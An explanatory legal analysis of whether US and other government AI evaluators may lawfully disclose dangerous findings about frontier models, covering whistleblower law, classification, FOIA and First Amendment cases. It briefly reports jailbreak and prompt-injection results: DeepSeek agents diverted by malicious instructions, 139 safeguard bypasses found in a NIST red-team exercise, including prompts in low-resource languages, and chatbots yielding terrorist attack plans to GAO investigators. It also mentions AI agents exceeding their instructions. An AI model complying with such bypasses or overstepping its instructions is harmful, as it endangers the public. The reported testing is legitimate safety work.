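# Can government AI evaluators lawfully disclose dangerous findings about frontier models?

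## Who tests AI models for governments and what limits their speech

Several governments employ people to test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, often before the public can use them. The testers look for abilities that could do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or guiding someone through making a biological weapon. They sometimes find one, and the law on what they may then say, and to whom, mostly grew out of disputes over air security, surveillance, vaccines and war.

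Some government AI evaluators are civil servants, some are soldiers or intelligence staff, and some work for private contractors. Their legal status determines which secrecy rules bind them and which law, if any, protects them from retaliation.

### The evaluators

The main civilian testing body in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and in autumn 2026 it was officially renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after President Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence". By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Its annual budget is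 $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, as ABC News reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The Whistleblower Protection Act (WPA) protects CAISI's civil servants, like most federal civilian employees, from retaliation for disclosing certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger.

Their position is not fully settled. In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to a report in The Information cited in Reuters's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A month later ABC News described an informal arrangement under which CAISI officials report to a White House office. Commerce remains the employer under an informal arrangement, but an actual transfer might change that. A change of employer could matter because the Office of Special Counsel (OSC), which investigates retaliation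 against federal employees, has jurisdiction only at "most agencies", according to the White House's *Know Your Rights When Reporting Wrongs* (2026).

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, has a leading role in the classified testing of models' hacking ability under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026. Its director sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and the Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that no outsider can catch an error. The Whistleblower Protection Act (WPA) would not protect an NSA evaluator who disagreed with the director. The National Security Law Firm's *Federal Whistleblower Legal Strategy Guide for Government Employees* notes that the act excludes military personnel and employees of certain intelligence agencies. Separate, generally narrower rules cover both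 groups.

The NSA is itself part of the Defense Department, most of whose other civilian employees do fall under the WPA. So two civilians in one department could test the same model and have different rights. David Cattler, as director of the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, pointed the agency's staff to their supervisors, two inspector general hotlines and the OSC. (An inspector general is an official inside an agency who investigates misconduct there.)

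The government also relies on people who are not its employees. Private companies and universities run nearly all of the Energy Department's national laboratories under contract. Ten of those laboratories, including the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2024), joined the government's testing taskforce, TRAINS, at its founding in November 2024. CAISI also has research agreements with outside bodies such as METR, RAND and SecureBio, according to a presentation by NIST (2026). The Federation of American Scientists wants federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to act as independent assessors, so the group of contractors may grow. Contractors can take on many of a civil servant's duties without the same status. For example, the Department of Commerce's *Scientific Integrity* order (2026) binds contractors and partners as well as employees.

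A single test can involve all of these people. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the Defense Department, the NSA, the Department of Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency (CISA) and the National Institutes of Health among the founding members of TRAINS. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part. A civil servant, an army officer and a laboratory contractor might all read the same alarming result, but different legal rules would limit what each could disclose.

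In the United Kingdom, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does most of this testing. It is part of a government department, and its staff are civil servants, some on loan from elsewhere. They test models before and after release and share their findings with companies, national security partners and foreign counterparts, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. The European Union's AI Office is part of the European Commission, so its officials work under EU staff rules rather than the employment law of Belgium or any other member state. In May 2026, UK AISI announced an agreement to share research findings with its Australian counterpart, so an evaluator in one country may hold another country's secrets.

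### What a dangerous finding looks like

A finding is a test result or a conclusion drawn from one. Governments share test methods much more freely than findings. In November 2026 NIST released *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) for public comment. It is draft guidance on measuring "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from a model's help. By then, ABC News reported, CAISI had stopped publishing its research, and in August Congress had begun asking why reports on particular systems no longer appeared.

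An evaluator might find that a model can take over a water utility's control systems with little human help. According to NIST, developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards because testers want to know the models' full capabilities. The version on sale may refuse the same request. A superior could therefore have a good reason for not acting on the finding, and the evaluator's warning is far more convincing if further tests show that the safeguards also fail.

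Revealing a danger also differs from revealing how to cause it. The sentence about the water utility gives the public a reason to demand a delay but gives an attacker very little. Anyone who obtained the prompts that drew out the behaviour, the transcripts or the working attack code, however, could use them. Officials have published findings about dangerous abilities without such details before. When the British institute released its first results in 2024, it described the cyber, chemical and biological abilities of five models, identifying them by colour instead of product name, as Tech.eu reported in *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024).

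That technique has limits. A warning about a particular release has to identify the model, because nobody can postpone a launch without knowing which model is meant. In cybersecurity, warnings are also harder to separate from information that helps attackers. If evaluators report only that a certain type of controller has an exploitable flaw, attackers learn where to look. Where the government has classified the threshold for dangerous hacking ability, even the statement that a model crossed it may be secret.

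### One evaluator, ten days

Suppose an evaluator at CAISI tests an unreleased model and makes the water-utility finding, and the safeguards do not hold. The evaluator sends a written report to a supervisor, who passes it on. No one asks the developer to delay the release, which is ten days away, and no one explains why not.

In the unclassified version of this example, the developer supplied the model under an agreement that keeps the results between the company and the government, and the file contains no national security secrets. In the classified version, the finding is identical, but the test ran on a secure government network and the report is marked "Secret". The evaluator's legal position is far worse in the classified version, although the danger to the water supply is the same. The classified version is realistic because CAISI's May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft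 and xAI allow testing in classified environments.

### Four limits on what the evaluator can say

The mildest limit is the employer's control over official statements. The Department of Commerce sets its rules in its *Public Communications* order (2008), which it still listed as applicable in August 2026. An evaluator there needs approval before giving the media an official statement, which roughly means anything that a superior requested or that the evaluator prepared on working time, with government resources or with colleagues' help. Scientific research has an easier approval process, in which managers may not withhold approval because of the policy implications. That process doesn't apply if the material includes proprietary or classified information, as it probably would in both versions of the example.

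An evaluator who instead writes as a private citizen on a subject related to the job must submit the text for review, which can take up to fourteen days, and the model will be released in ten. In emergencies, "especially where there is an imminent risk to life or property", staff can make an official statement without prior approval if they follow their unit's procedures and the law. It is debatable whether an upcoming product launch qualifies, because the harm would come later and through other people's actions. If approval is refused, the employee can appeal, and a ruling should come within two business days. The order does not cover information given to Congress, and the WPA takes precedence over it. An employee who breaches the order faces disciplinary action at most.

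Confidentiality toward the developer is a stronger limit. CAISI's memoranda with frontier companies provide for what NIST calls "confidential sharing of evaluation results", and the Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency either. There is a decent argument for confidentiality, because testing is voluntary and one leak might persuade a company to stop handing over unreleased models with the safeguards off. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part. The argument weakens when the government does not act on a grave finding, since early access was meant to allow early action.

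These agreements bind the government as an institution. The evaluator's personal duty of confidentiality comes from employment rules and the Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime for federal employees to release companies' trade secrets without legal authority. A warning without details may contain no trade secrets, but it could well contain some if it includes benchmark scores, an unannounced launch date and a description of how the model works.

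US agencies label much of their unclassified material "controlled unclassified information", a category for material that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits them to protect. It includes companies' business information and details of security flaws. Britain's "Official-Sensitive" marking serves a similar purpose. The legal force of these labels depends on the rule behind them. An act of Congress that forbids release counts for much more than an agency's own policy, and the Supreme Court case of Robert MacLean, an air marshal who went to the press, depended on that difference.

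Classification is the most severe limit. The government marks information as secret because its release could harm national security, and only people with a security clearance and a need to know may see it. Disclosing it without authorization can be a crime, and the WPA does not protect an employee who gives classified information to the public.

### Crime, job and clearance

An evaluator who discloses a finding faces three separate legal questions: whether the disclosure is a crime, whether the employer can dismiss or demote them for it, and whether the government can take away their clearance. The law can protect an evaluator on one of these questions but not on another.

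The *Security Termination Statement* (2026) of Sandia National Laboratories, a federally funded laboratory that works on nuclear weapons, lists the consequences of disclosing classified information without authorisation. Such disclosure may violate several criminal statutes. Breaching the standard nondisclosure agreement may also end a person's clearance, position of trust or employment. The government can pursue these penalties and still prosecute the person.

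The law forbids employers to punish someone for making a "protected disclosure", but that status does not generally protect the person from prosecution. It may not save their security clearance either. US clearance rules count the mishandling of proprietary and other protected information against the holder even when none of it is classified, so an evaluator who disclosed only unclassified information could commit no crime and still lose access to the classified part of the work. For many evaluators, that would end the job in practice, whatever a tribunal later decided about the dismissal.

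### The same words to different people

Whether a disclosure is protected depends partly on who receives it. The Office of Special Counsel's *Your Rights When Reporting Wrongs* (2026) says a protected disclosure can report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" and can go to supervisors, senior leaders, inspectors general, the OSC, Congress or people outside the agency. If the information is classified or a law protects it from public release, the disclosure must go through a confidential channel, such as an inspector general or the OSC. Certain members of Congress may also receive classified disclosures. The White House version names Congress as a confidential channel without mentioning this limit, which could mislead an evaluator into thinking that any member may receive them.

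An evaluator who tells a developer about a dangerous finding in its own model reveals none of the company's secrets, and the developer is the only audience that can postpone the release by itself. Developers also receive findings routinely, since CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, work with companies to find and fix weaknesses, as the Institute describes. But an evaluator who contacts the company after superiors have decided not to disclose the finding is acting outside these official exchanges and, if the finding is classified, may be passing government secrets to people without clearance.

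For a civil servant at CAISI the position is roughly this:

| Audience | Unclassified version | Classified version |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | No crime; the WPA generally protects the job; little risk to the clearance | Much the same, if the supervisor has the right clearance and the report travels on secure systems |
| Inspector general or OSC | No crime; strong protection for the job | The safest route outside the chain of command, again by secure means |
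| Congress | No crime in the ordinary case; protection for the job | Safe only with members and staff who have authority to receive the material |
| Developer | Little secrecy at stake; possible discipline for unauthorised contact | Possible crime, and a threat to job and clearance, unless the agency has approved the exchange |
| Press | Possible crime if trade secrets are included; protection for the job depends on whether a law forbids the release; some risk to the clearance | Possible prosecution; no WPA protection; probable loss of the clearance |

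NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) similarly treats coordinating with affected parties, notifying government and sharing information publicly as separate steps. These voluntary practices cover incidents in which AI agents exceed their instructions. However, they are addressed to organisations that train or evaluate AI agents, and do not authorise an individual evaluator to take any of those steps alone.

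The safest audiences can be slow. After receiving a disclosure, the OSC has 45 days to decide whether there is a "substantial likelihood" that the alleged wrongdoing occurred. If so, it can require the head of the agency to investigate, but in this example that agency is the department that did nothing. The OSC cannot make a private company hold back a model. Even if an evaluator files correctly on the first of the ten days, the company may still release the model five weeks before the OSC's first deadline.

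## The June 2026 order to stop publishing US model evaluations

An evaluator would have less need to disclose dangerous findings outside the agency if the agency published them itself. CAISI used to publish some, but in June 2026 officials reportedly told it to stop issuing public reports on its evaluations. A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that made the NSA's director the judge of models' hacking ability. The instruction is separate from the executive order, and the two restrict evaluators in different ways.

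### What CAISI had published

On September 30, 2025, CAISI released a comparison of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on US frontier models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task. When testers used a common technique to bypass safeguards, that model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models.

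In a second evaluation, released on May 1, 2026, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading US models. On 285 difficult hacking challenges, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 71%, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 solved 46%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro solved an estimated 32%. The US government was therefore still publishing hacking scores for American models less than six weeks before the reported halt.

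Those models, however, were already on the market. NIST's list of CAISI's work shows that the unit, under its earlier name, had announced joint pre-release testing of a model with its British counterpart. The DeepSeek reports did not cover pre-release testing, so an evaluator with a serious finding about an unreleased model would have been asking CAISI to publish more than it recently had.

### A finished study that NIST never released

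NIST had already kept one set of findings from the public. In October 2024, NIST and the company Humane Intelligence ran a two-day exercise at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, in which about 40 researchers attacked AI systems. They found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which summarises an investigation by WIRED. For example, Meta's Llama model gave out information about joining terrorist groups when the researchers asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. The exercise also tested NIST's guide to AI risks, and some of its categories were reportedly too vague to use.

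NIST did not publish the researchers' report. A participant confirmed this in *unofficial publication* (2025) and pointed to the date, January 2025, when the presidency changed hands. WIRED's sources said officials had held the report back to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said that releasing similar studies had been "very difficult" under President Biden as well. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment, so only anonymous accounts support the motive, but there is good evidence that the report was never published. None of these accounts suggests that anyone classified the report, and an agency that controls publication can withhold a finding without classifying it.

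### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on June 2, 2026. The full text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), does not mention CAISI or require anyone to stop publishing. Section 3 covers frontier models.

Section 3(a) sets up a classified process for measuring models' advanced hacking abilities, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models cross it, after consulting the National Cyber Director (a White House official), the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and Defense Department officials. NIST's director advises on the design of the process, but the order does not list NIST among those the NSA must consult about a particular model. Agencies share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but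 the order does not provide for a public version.

The process covers only hacking, so it clearly applies to the water-utility finding. If an evaluator found that a model could help someone make a pathogen, section 3(a) would not be grounds for classifying the result, although other rules might be.

Section 3(b) calls for a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". These partners are outside organisations, chosen with the government's help, that get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences. The government's access comes with requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. Insider risk usually means the danger that people with authorised access will leak or steal something, which from a developer's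 point of view includes an evaluator who is considering an unapproved disclosure.

Section 3(c) says that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) infers that developers could release a model even if the government still had concerns after 30 days. But ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Superiors who received the evaluator's warning therefore could not simply reply that the government had no way to restrict a model.

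### The instruction to CAISI

The Wall Street Journal reported the instruction on June 9, citing unnamed sources. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which recounts the Journal's story, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the executive order. The Journal's sources expected CAISI to keep testing models and working with other agencies. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, describes the instruction as a direction to stop publishing. In November, ABC News still described CAISI as having stopped publishing its research, although one might have expected a pause to end once the new framework was ready in August.

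That description is too broad, because CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page report on a Chinese model, is dated July 8, a month after the reported halt. It also compares the model with a US one, rating its hacking ability as similar to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6. NIST's list includes an entry on Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, as well as joint work with UK AISI and new draft guidance.

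Both Z.ai models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them, and CAISI needs no confidentiality agreement to test them. Policy also supports the exception, since Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directs CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models. As a result, CAISI will probably still report on the weaknesses of Chinese models but keep new findings about unreleased American models inside the government.

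### From the senator's letter to the lawsuit

The first objection from Congress was a friendly letter that Ted Budd, a Republican senator, sent to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, on June 26 (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Budd supported the NSA's involvement and asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He praised CAISI in particular for showing how Chinese models compared with American ones. The White House could meet much of his request without publishing anything about an unreleased US model.

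CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, according to *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026). The previous director had served only days. NIST's head took over as acting director, so CAISI had no permanent leader to argue for publication.

The White House completed its framework by the August deadline but planned to share the details only with participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that, according to people briefed on meetings at the White House, the framework covered closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but did not clearly define "state-of-the-art".

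Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework on August 7 under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request records from federal agencies. It sued on September 1. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes the group's complaint that the executive branch was choosing which companies could release products, and which customers could have them, without oversight from Congress or the public. The government soon handed over 132 pages but blacked out nearly everything of substance, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026).

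The group then narrowed its request. On October 30 the government replied that it had found 30 relevant records, totaling 60 pages, and would release none of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) identifies the records as the seven-page framework, a draft executive order that touched on legal authority, and 28 messages to AI companies about which trusted partners could have early access. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the government refused despite a September agreement with the group. As of early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's reasons.

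That month two former officials told the Associated Press (AP) that CAISI has an informal reporting line to the White House. Critics told the AP that the White House might alter or play down findings to please the technology industry. Others argued that being closer to the president could bring the small unit more prominence and perhaps more money. An evaluator might reasonably worry that, if the office now supervising CAISI also supports the halt, a complaint sent up the chain of command would end with officials who want the findings withheld.

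### The case for secrecy and the critics' reply

The government wrote in its October letter that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". This is plausible for some of the material. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, opposes the order but grants that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and cannot detect. A developer that knew the exact threshold could also tune a model to score just below it. After a public warning that an unreleased model can break into water utilities, foreign spies would know which company to steal from. A few weeks of silence might let the utilities use the model to find and fix their own weaknesses first, which is the purpose of trusted-partner access.

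Secrecy also helps the government get access to the models in the first place. Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order*, a law firm's advice to developers, calls the confidentiality protections critical for companies that want to keep their models from spreading further, including through public records requests. The Congressional Research Service adds that federal systems holding sensitive model details could attract attackers, so it makes some sense to let fewer people see those details.

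Hickok replies that the government also judges the safety of drugs and vehicles, but with published criteria or with records that courts, journalists and independent experts can eventually examine. The order requires no unclassified summary for Congress. Security staff at companies that run critical infrastructure may never learn how dangerous a model is, even though they would have to defend against it. Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead counsel, told Marcus that secrecy makes corruption more likely, as well as mistakes that openness could prevent.

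Security is a strong reason to withhold test questions, thresholds and unrepaired flaws. It is a much weaker reason to withhold the framework's terms and legal basis, which would be of little use to an attacker. The security case for withholding findings is stronger than for the terms but weaker than for the test questions. CAISI's DeepSeek reports show that a government can publish a hacking score without publishing the method, but they covered models that people could already use. For an unreleased model, the risk of alerting thieves justifies some delay, but not silence after the developer has released the model with the danger still in it.

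### Does the instruction make a finding secret?

Judging by the press accounts, the June instruction was a management decision about what CAISI publishes in its own name. A direction to stop issuing reports does not classify an evaluator's findings, so unclassified findings stayed unclassified. To classify information under President Obama's 2009 executive order, an authorized official must decide that disclosure could harm national security, then mark the document with a level of secrecy, a reason and a date or event for declassification.

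The instruction creates no new crime, but an employee who published an official report in defiance of it could be disciplined. In Robert MacLean's case, the Supreme Court considered whether an employee who disobeys an agency's instruction also loses whistleblower protection.

I don't expect an evaluator to succeed by objecting that Cairncross works for the White House while CAISI's staff work for the Commerce Department. The executive order does preserve the legal authority of departments and their heads, but Commerce officials can adopt the instruction as their own, and an agency can generally choose not to publish a report.

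Commerce could not lawfully enforce any nondisclosure terms in the framework on CAISI's civil servants unless they came with a statement that whistleblower rights still apply. Federal law requires that statement in any nondisclosure policy or agreement that an agency covered by the WPA enforces on its employees. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) says that the framework is supposed to spell out nondisclosure requirements, but outsiders cannot check for the statement while the text remains secret.

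The NSA-led benchmarking process produces classified information. A score from a classified benchmark is classified, and it stays classified if an evaluator copies it into an ordinary email. If the evaluator discovered the same model ability with CAISI's own tests on an unclassified system, the finding would start out unclassified, although an official could classify it later. The evaluator's legal position may therefore depend on which test produced the result.

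### Which FOIA exemptions could cover test results

Protect Democracy did not ask for test results, so its lawsuit will not settle whether the public can have them. But the government relied on four exemptions that would probably come up in any request for a CAISI finding. An exemption allows an agency to refuse a request but does not in itself forbid an employee to speak, although it may rest on a secrecy law that does.

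The government applied Exemption 1, which covers properly classified information, to the framework, although The Next Web had reported in August that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework was not. The report may have been wrong, or officials may have classified the framework afterwards. The 2009 rules allow them to do so even after a FOIA request arrives, if a senior official takes part in the decision. An evaluator who relies on a document being unclassified should check that it still is.

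Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects. Here the government cited the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields certain information about threats and defences that companies share with the government. A developer's report of a security flaw might qualify, but a result that CAISI's staff produced is less likely to, since no company shared it.

Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the government obtains from outside sources. The government applied it to the messages about trusted partners, which it said drew on companies' confidential customer lists. Courts have generally refused to apply this exemption to information that the government generates itself. A hacking score from CAISI's own test arguably falls into that category, even though a company owns the model. The report containing the score might still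 include details that the developer supplied. The agency should then black out those details and release the rest, if it can reasonably separate them.

Exemption 5 covers internal deliberations, legal advice and presidential communications. The protection for deliberations usually covers opinions and recommendations but not plain facts. An agency could easily withhold an evaluator's advice to seek a delay, but would have more trouble withholding the number of times the model took over a simulated water plant. The presidential communications privilege is broader and can cover a whole document, including the facts in it. If CAISI's officials start sending findings to the president's advisers, the government may be able to withhold more of their work.

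None of this would help within ten days. Protect Democracy waited twelve weeks from its request to the October refusal.

### The Government Accountability Office's tests

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, published its own tests of AI chatbots in November 2026. *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026) reports that safeguards on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok failed to stop GAO investigators from developing detailed plans for attacks. These were American products, and the findings were at least as alarming as anything in CAISI's DeepSeek reports. But the GAO is part of the legislative branch, so the White House cannot direct its staff as it can direct the Commerce Department's.

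The GAO also had an easier task because it tested chatbots that were already public, so it needed no special access from the developers. CAISI often gets access to models before release and with their safeguards removed, in exchange for confidentiality. The GAO could test the model in the water-utility example, but only after the release that the evaluator wanted to delay.

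## Garcetti v. Ceballos: warnings written as part of the job

The evaluator in the running example first sent a written report to a supervisor. If the supervisor had responded by moving the evaluator off testing work, the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech would almost certainly not have helped. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the U.S. Supreme Court held 5–4 that the Constitution does not protect public employees from discipline for what they say as part of their official duties.

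### The memo about the search warrant

Richard Ceballos was a deputy district attorney in Los Angeles County with some responsibility for supervising other prosecutors. In February 2000 a defence lawyer told him that the affidavit (sworn statement) police had used to get a search warrant was inaccurate. Ceballos visited the place it described. The affidavit mentioned a long driveway that he thought was really a separate roadway. It also said that tyre tracks led from a stripped-down truck to the property, but parts of the road surface were unlikely to show tracks. He phoned the deputy sheriff who had sworn the affidavit but did not get a satisfactory explanation.

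On March 2 Ceballos sent his superior, Frank Sundstedt, a memo recommending that the office drop the case. A meeting with the sheriff's department became heated, and Sundstedt went ahead with the prosecution. The defence called Ceballos as a witness, but the judge rejected the challenge to the warrant. Ceballos said that his superiors then reassigned him to a lesser post, transferred him to another courthouse and denied him a promotion. They denied retaliating and cited staffing needs. The trial judge in his lawsuit ruled that the Constitution did not protect the memo, so the courts did not have to decide who was right before the case reached the Supreme Court.

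An appeals court disagreed because the memo described government misconduct and the superiors had not even suggested that it disrupted the office. But the Supreme Court's majority ruled against Ceballos because he had conceded that he wrote the memo as part of his job.

### How the constitutional test works

For much of the twentieth century, American courts let governments attach almost any condition to a public job. Oliver Wendell Holmes, then a Massachusetts judge, had written in 1892 that a policeman might have a constitutional right to talk politics but had no constitutional right to be a policeman.

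The modern test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968). An Illinois school board had fired a teacher, Marvin Pickering, for a letter in a local newspaper criticising how the board raised and spent money. The Court decided judges must weigh an employee's interest, as a citizen, in commenting on matters of public concern against the government's interest, as an employer, in running its services efficiently. Pickering won even though some of his statements were false. Nobody had proved that he made them knowingly or recklessly, he did not work closely with the people he criticised, and the board had no evidence that the letter had harmed the schools. The spending figures were public, so the board could easily have corrected him.

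An evaluator could not count on that last point. If the results are secret, outsiders can't check a warning, and the agency may be unable to rebut it without revealing more. The justices left open whether an employer could require employees to check their claims carefully when errors would be hard to counter. They also said some jobs might require so much confidentiality that even "completely correct public statements" might justify dismissal.

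In *Connick v. Myers* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court made "public concern" a difficult test for employee speech to meet. Sheila Myers, a New Orleans prosecutor unhappy about a transfer, gave 15 colleagues a questionnaire about transfers, morale and trust in their supervisors. Her boss fired her, and the Court upheld the dismissal 5–4. The justices judged whether her speech was of public concern by its "content, form, and context", and found that only the question about whether staff felt pressure to work in political campaigns qualified. That question's limited public concern did not outweigh her boss's reasonable belief that the questionnaire would damage working relationships, and he did not have to wait for the damage to occur.

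The Court added that an employer may need a stronger justification when the speech more substantially involves matters of public concern. A model that can take over a water utility is a matter of public concern. But an evaluator who put a warning about it in the same message as a complaint about a missed promotion would make it easier for the agency to treat the whole message as a grievance.

*Garcetti* added a step before the balancing, in which courts ask whether the employee spoke as part of the job. If so, the constitutional claim fails, however important or accurate the speech was. The majority relied on the fact that Ceballos was paid to write such memos, not on the fact that he kept his memo inside the office or that it was about his work. It treated disciplining him as an exercise of "employer control over what the employer itself has commissioned or created". It also did not want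 judges supervising everyday communication between officials and their superiors.

An agency cannot avoid the rest of the test by writing a job description that covers everything, because courts must look at what the employee is actually expected to do.

The U.S. Supreme Court clarified the rule in *Lane v. Franks* (2014). Edward Lane ran a programme for underprivileged young people at an Alabama college. He audited its spending, found that a state legislator on the payroll was not showing up for work, and fired her. He later testified about this under subpoena at her criminal trials, and the college's president dismissed him. The lower courts held that Lane had spoken as an employee because he had learned everything he testified about through his job. All nine justices disagreed, because testifying in court was not part of Lane's job. They held that speech counts as employee speech only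 if the speech itself is "ordinarily within the scope" of the employee's duties. Speech about those duties does not automatically meet that test.

The college had no interest to weigh against Lane's right to testify, since his testimony was not false and he had not needlessly revealed confidential information. He still could not collect damages from the college's president personally, because the law had been unclear when the president fired him. Federal evaluators face a further obstacle, because Lane and Ceballos both sued under a statute that covers state and local officials. A federal civil servant generally has to take a constitutional complaint about discipline through the civil-service appeals system instead.

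### Five ways to give the same warning

The evaluator's internal report closely resembles Ceballos's memo. The agency pays the evaluator to test the model and write up the result, so the Constitution does not stop a supervisor from punishing the evaluator for it, even if every number is right. A follow-up message urging a delay would probably be unprotected too, because Ceballos was also advising his superior on what to do next.

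An **email to another agency**, such as one to a contact at CISA, the cybersecurity agency, is harder to classify. Some evaluators may routinely share results with CISA through the testing taskforce, and for them the email is probably part of the job. An evaluator who normally reports only to a supervisor has a better claim to be speaking as a citizen, particularly if a superior had forbidden the contact, because it is hard to argue that the job included something the boss prohibited. If the evaluator was speaking as a citizen, a court would weigh the evaluator's interests against the agency's. The agency could object that the evaluator went around the chain of command, but a discreet email to officials who protect water systems would harm confidentiality much less than a newspaper article.

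**Testimony to a legislature** gets strong protection if a committee subpoenas the evaluator personally. *Lane* was about criminal trials, but the Court's main reason was that a witness owes the truth to the public as well as to an employer, and that seems just as true of sworn testimony to Congress. Protection is much less clear if CAISI sends the evaluator to speak on its behalf. Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by two colleagues, pointed out that the Court had not decided whether protection extends to employers' chosen representatives, or to people who testify as a routine part of their work, such as laboratory analysts. A subpoenaed evaluator could also weaken their claim to protection by volunteering the prompts that produced the dangerous behaviour when the committee had asked only whether the model was dangerous.

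An **op-ed written at home** most resembles Pickering's letter. Writing for newspapers is not part of an evaluator's job, even if the op-ed uses knowledge gained at work, so the evaluator would reach the balancing stage but might lose there. The agency would find it difficult to punish an article arguing that the government should publish more test results, if the article revealed none. If the article named the model and described the finding, the agency could cite a serious interest in confidentiality, because developers supply unreleased models voluntarily and expect it. The evaluator's best answer is that the agency had the warning, did nothing and left water utilities exposed, and that the article disclosed no more than people needed to demand a delay. No Supreme Court decision on employee speech involves facts close enough to make the outcome predictable.

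An evaluator who gives an interview after resigning has no official duties and no job to lose, so the official-duties rule does not apply to what they say in it. Resigning does not retroactively protect the report they wrote before leaving. Some confidentiality obligations also outlast the job, and people who handled secrets may have to submit their writing for government review. The Supreme Court enforced that requirement against a former CIA officer in *Snepp v. United States* (1980).

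These answers assume that the finding in the example is unclassified. If it is classified, the evaluator should not expect the balancing test to protect a public disclosure.

### Why the most expert warning has the least protection

The internal report contains the success rates, the failed attempts and the tests with the safeguards switched on, all of which a supervisor can check. The op-ed has to leave most of that out, so its readers must largely trust the author. Yet the Constitution gives the op-ed more protection, because the agency pays the evaluator for the expertise that goes into the report. In his *Garcetti* dissent, Justice David Souter noted the odd result that, under the majority's reasoning, an employee who repeats an unprotected official statement in a letter to a newspaper may gain some protection for it.

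Justice John Paul Stevens thought it "perverse" to give employees a reason to go public before talking frankly to their superiors. The majority answered that agencies could avoid this by creating internal procedures that welcome criticism. That is sensible advice for an agency that wants to hear bad news, but it does not help evaluators at other agencies.

Souter, joined by two other justices, would have let courts balance the interests even when employees speak as part of their jobs. To keep out weak claims, he would have let employees win only if they had spoken responsibly on an unusually important matter, such as official dishonesty or a threat to health or safety. In an example close to AI testing, he asked whether government nuclear scientists speak under their official duties when they complain to supervisors that a colleague is mishandling radioactive material. He argued that the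 majority's rule would produce plenty of litigation over such questions.

A careful report on the water-utility finding would probably meet Souter's test. Justice Stephen Breyer, who also dissented, objected that the test would protect too much speech, because police officers, building inspectors and hospital workers deal with safety every day. He would have allowed balancing where an employee's profession and the Constitution both create a duty to speak, as when a prosecutor must give the defence evidence that helps the accused. AI evaluators have no comparable constitutional duty and no licensing body that could discipline them for staying silent, so Breyer's narrower exception would probably not cover them.

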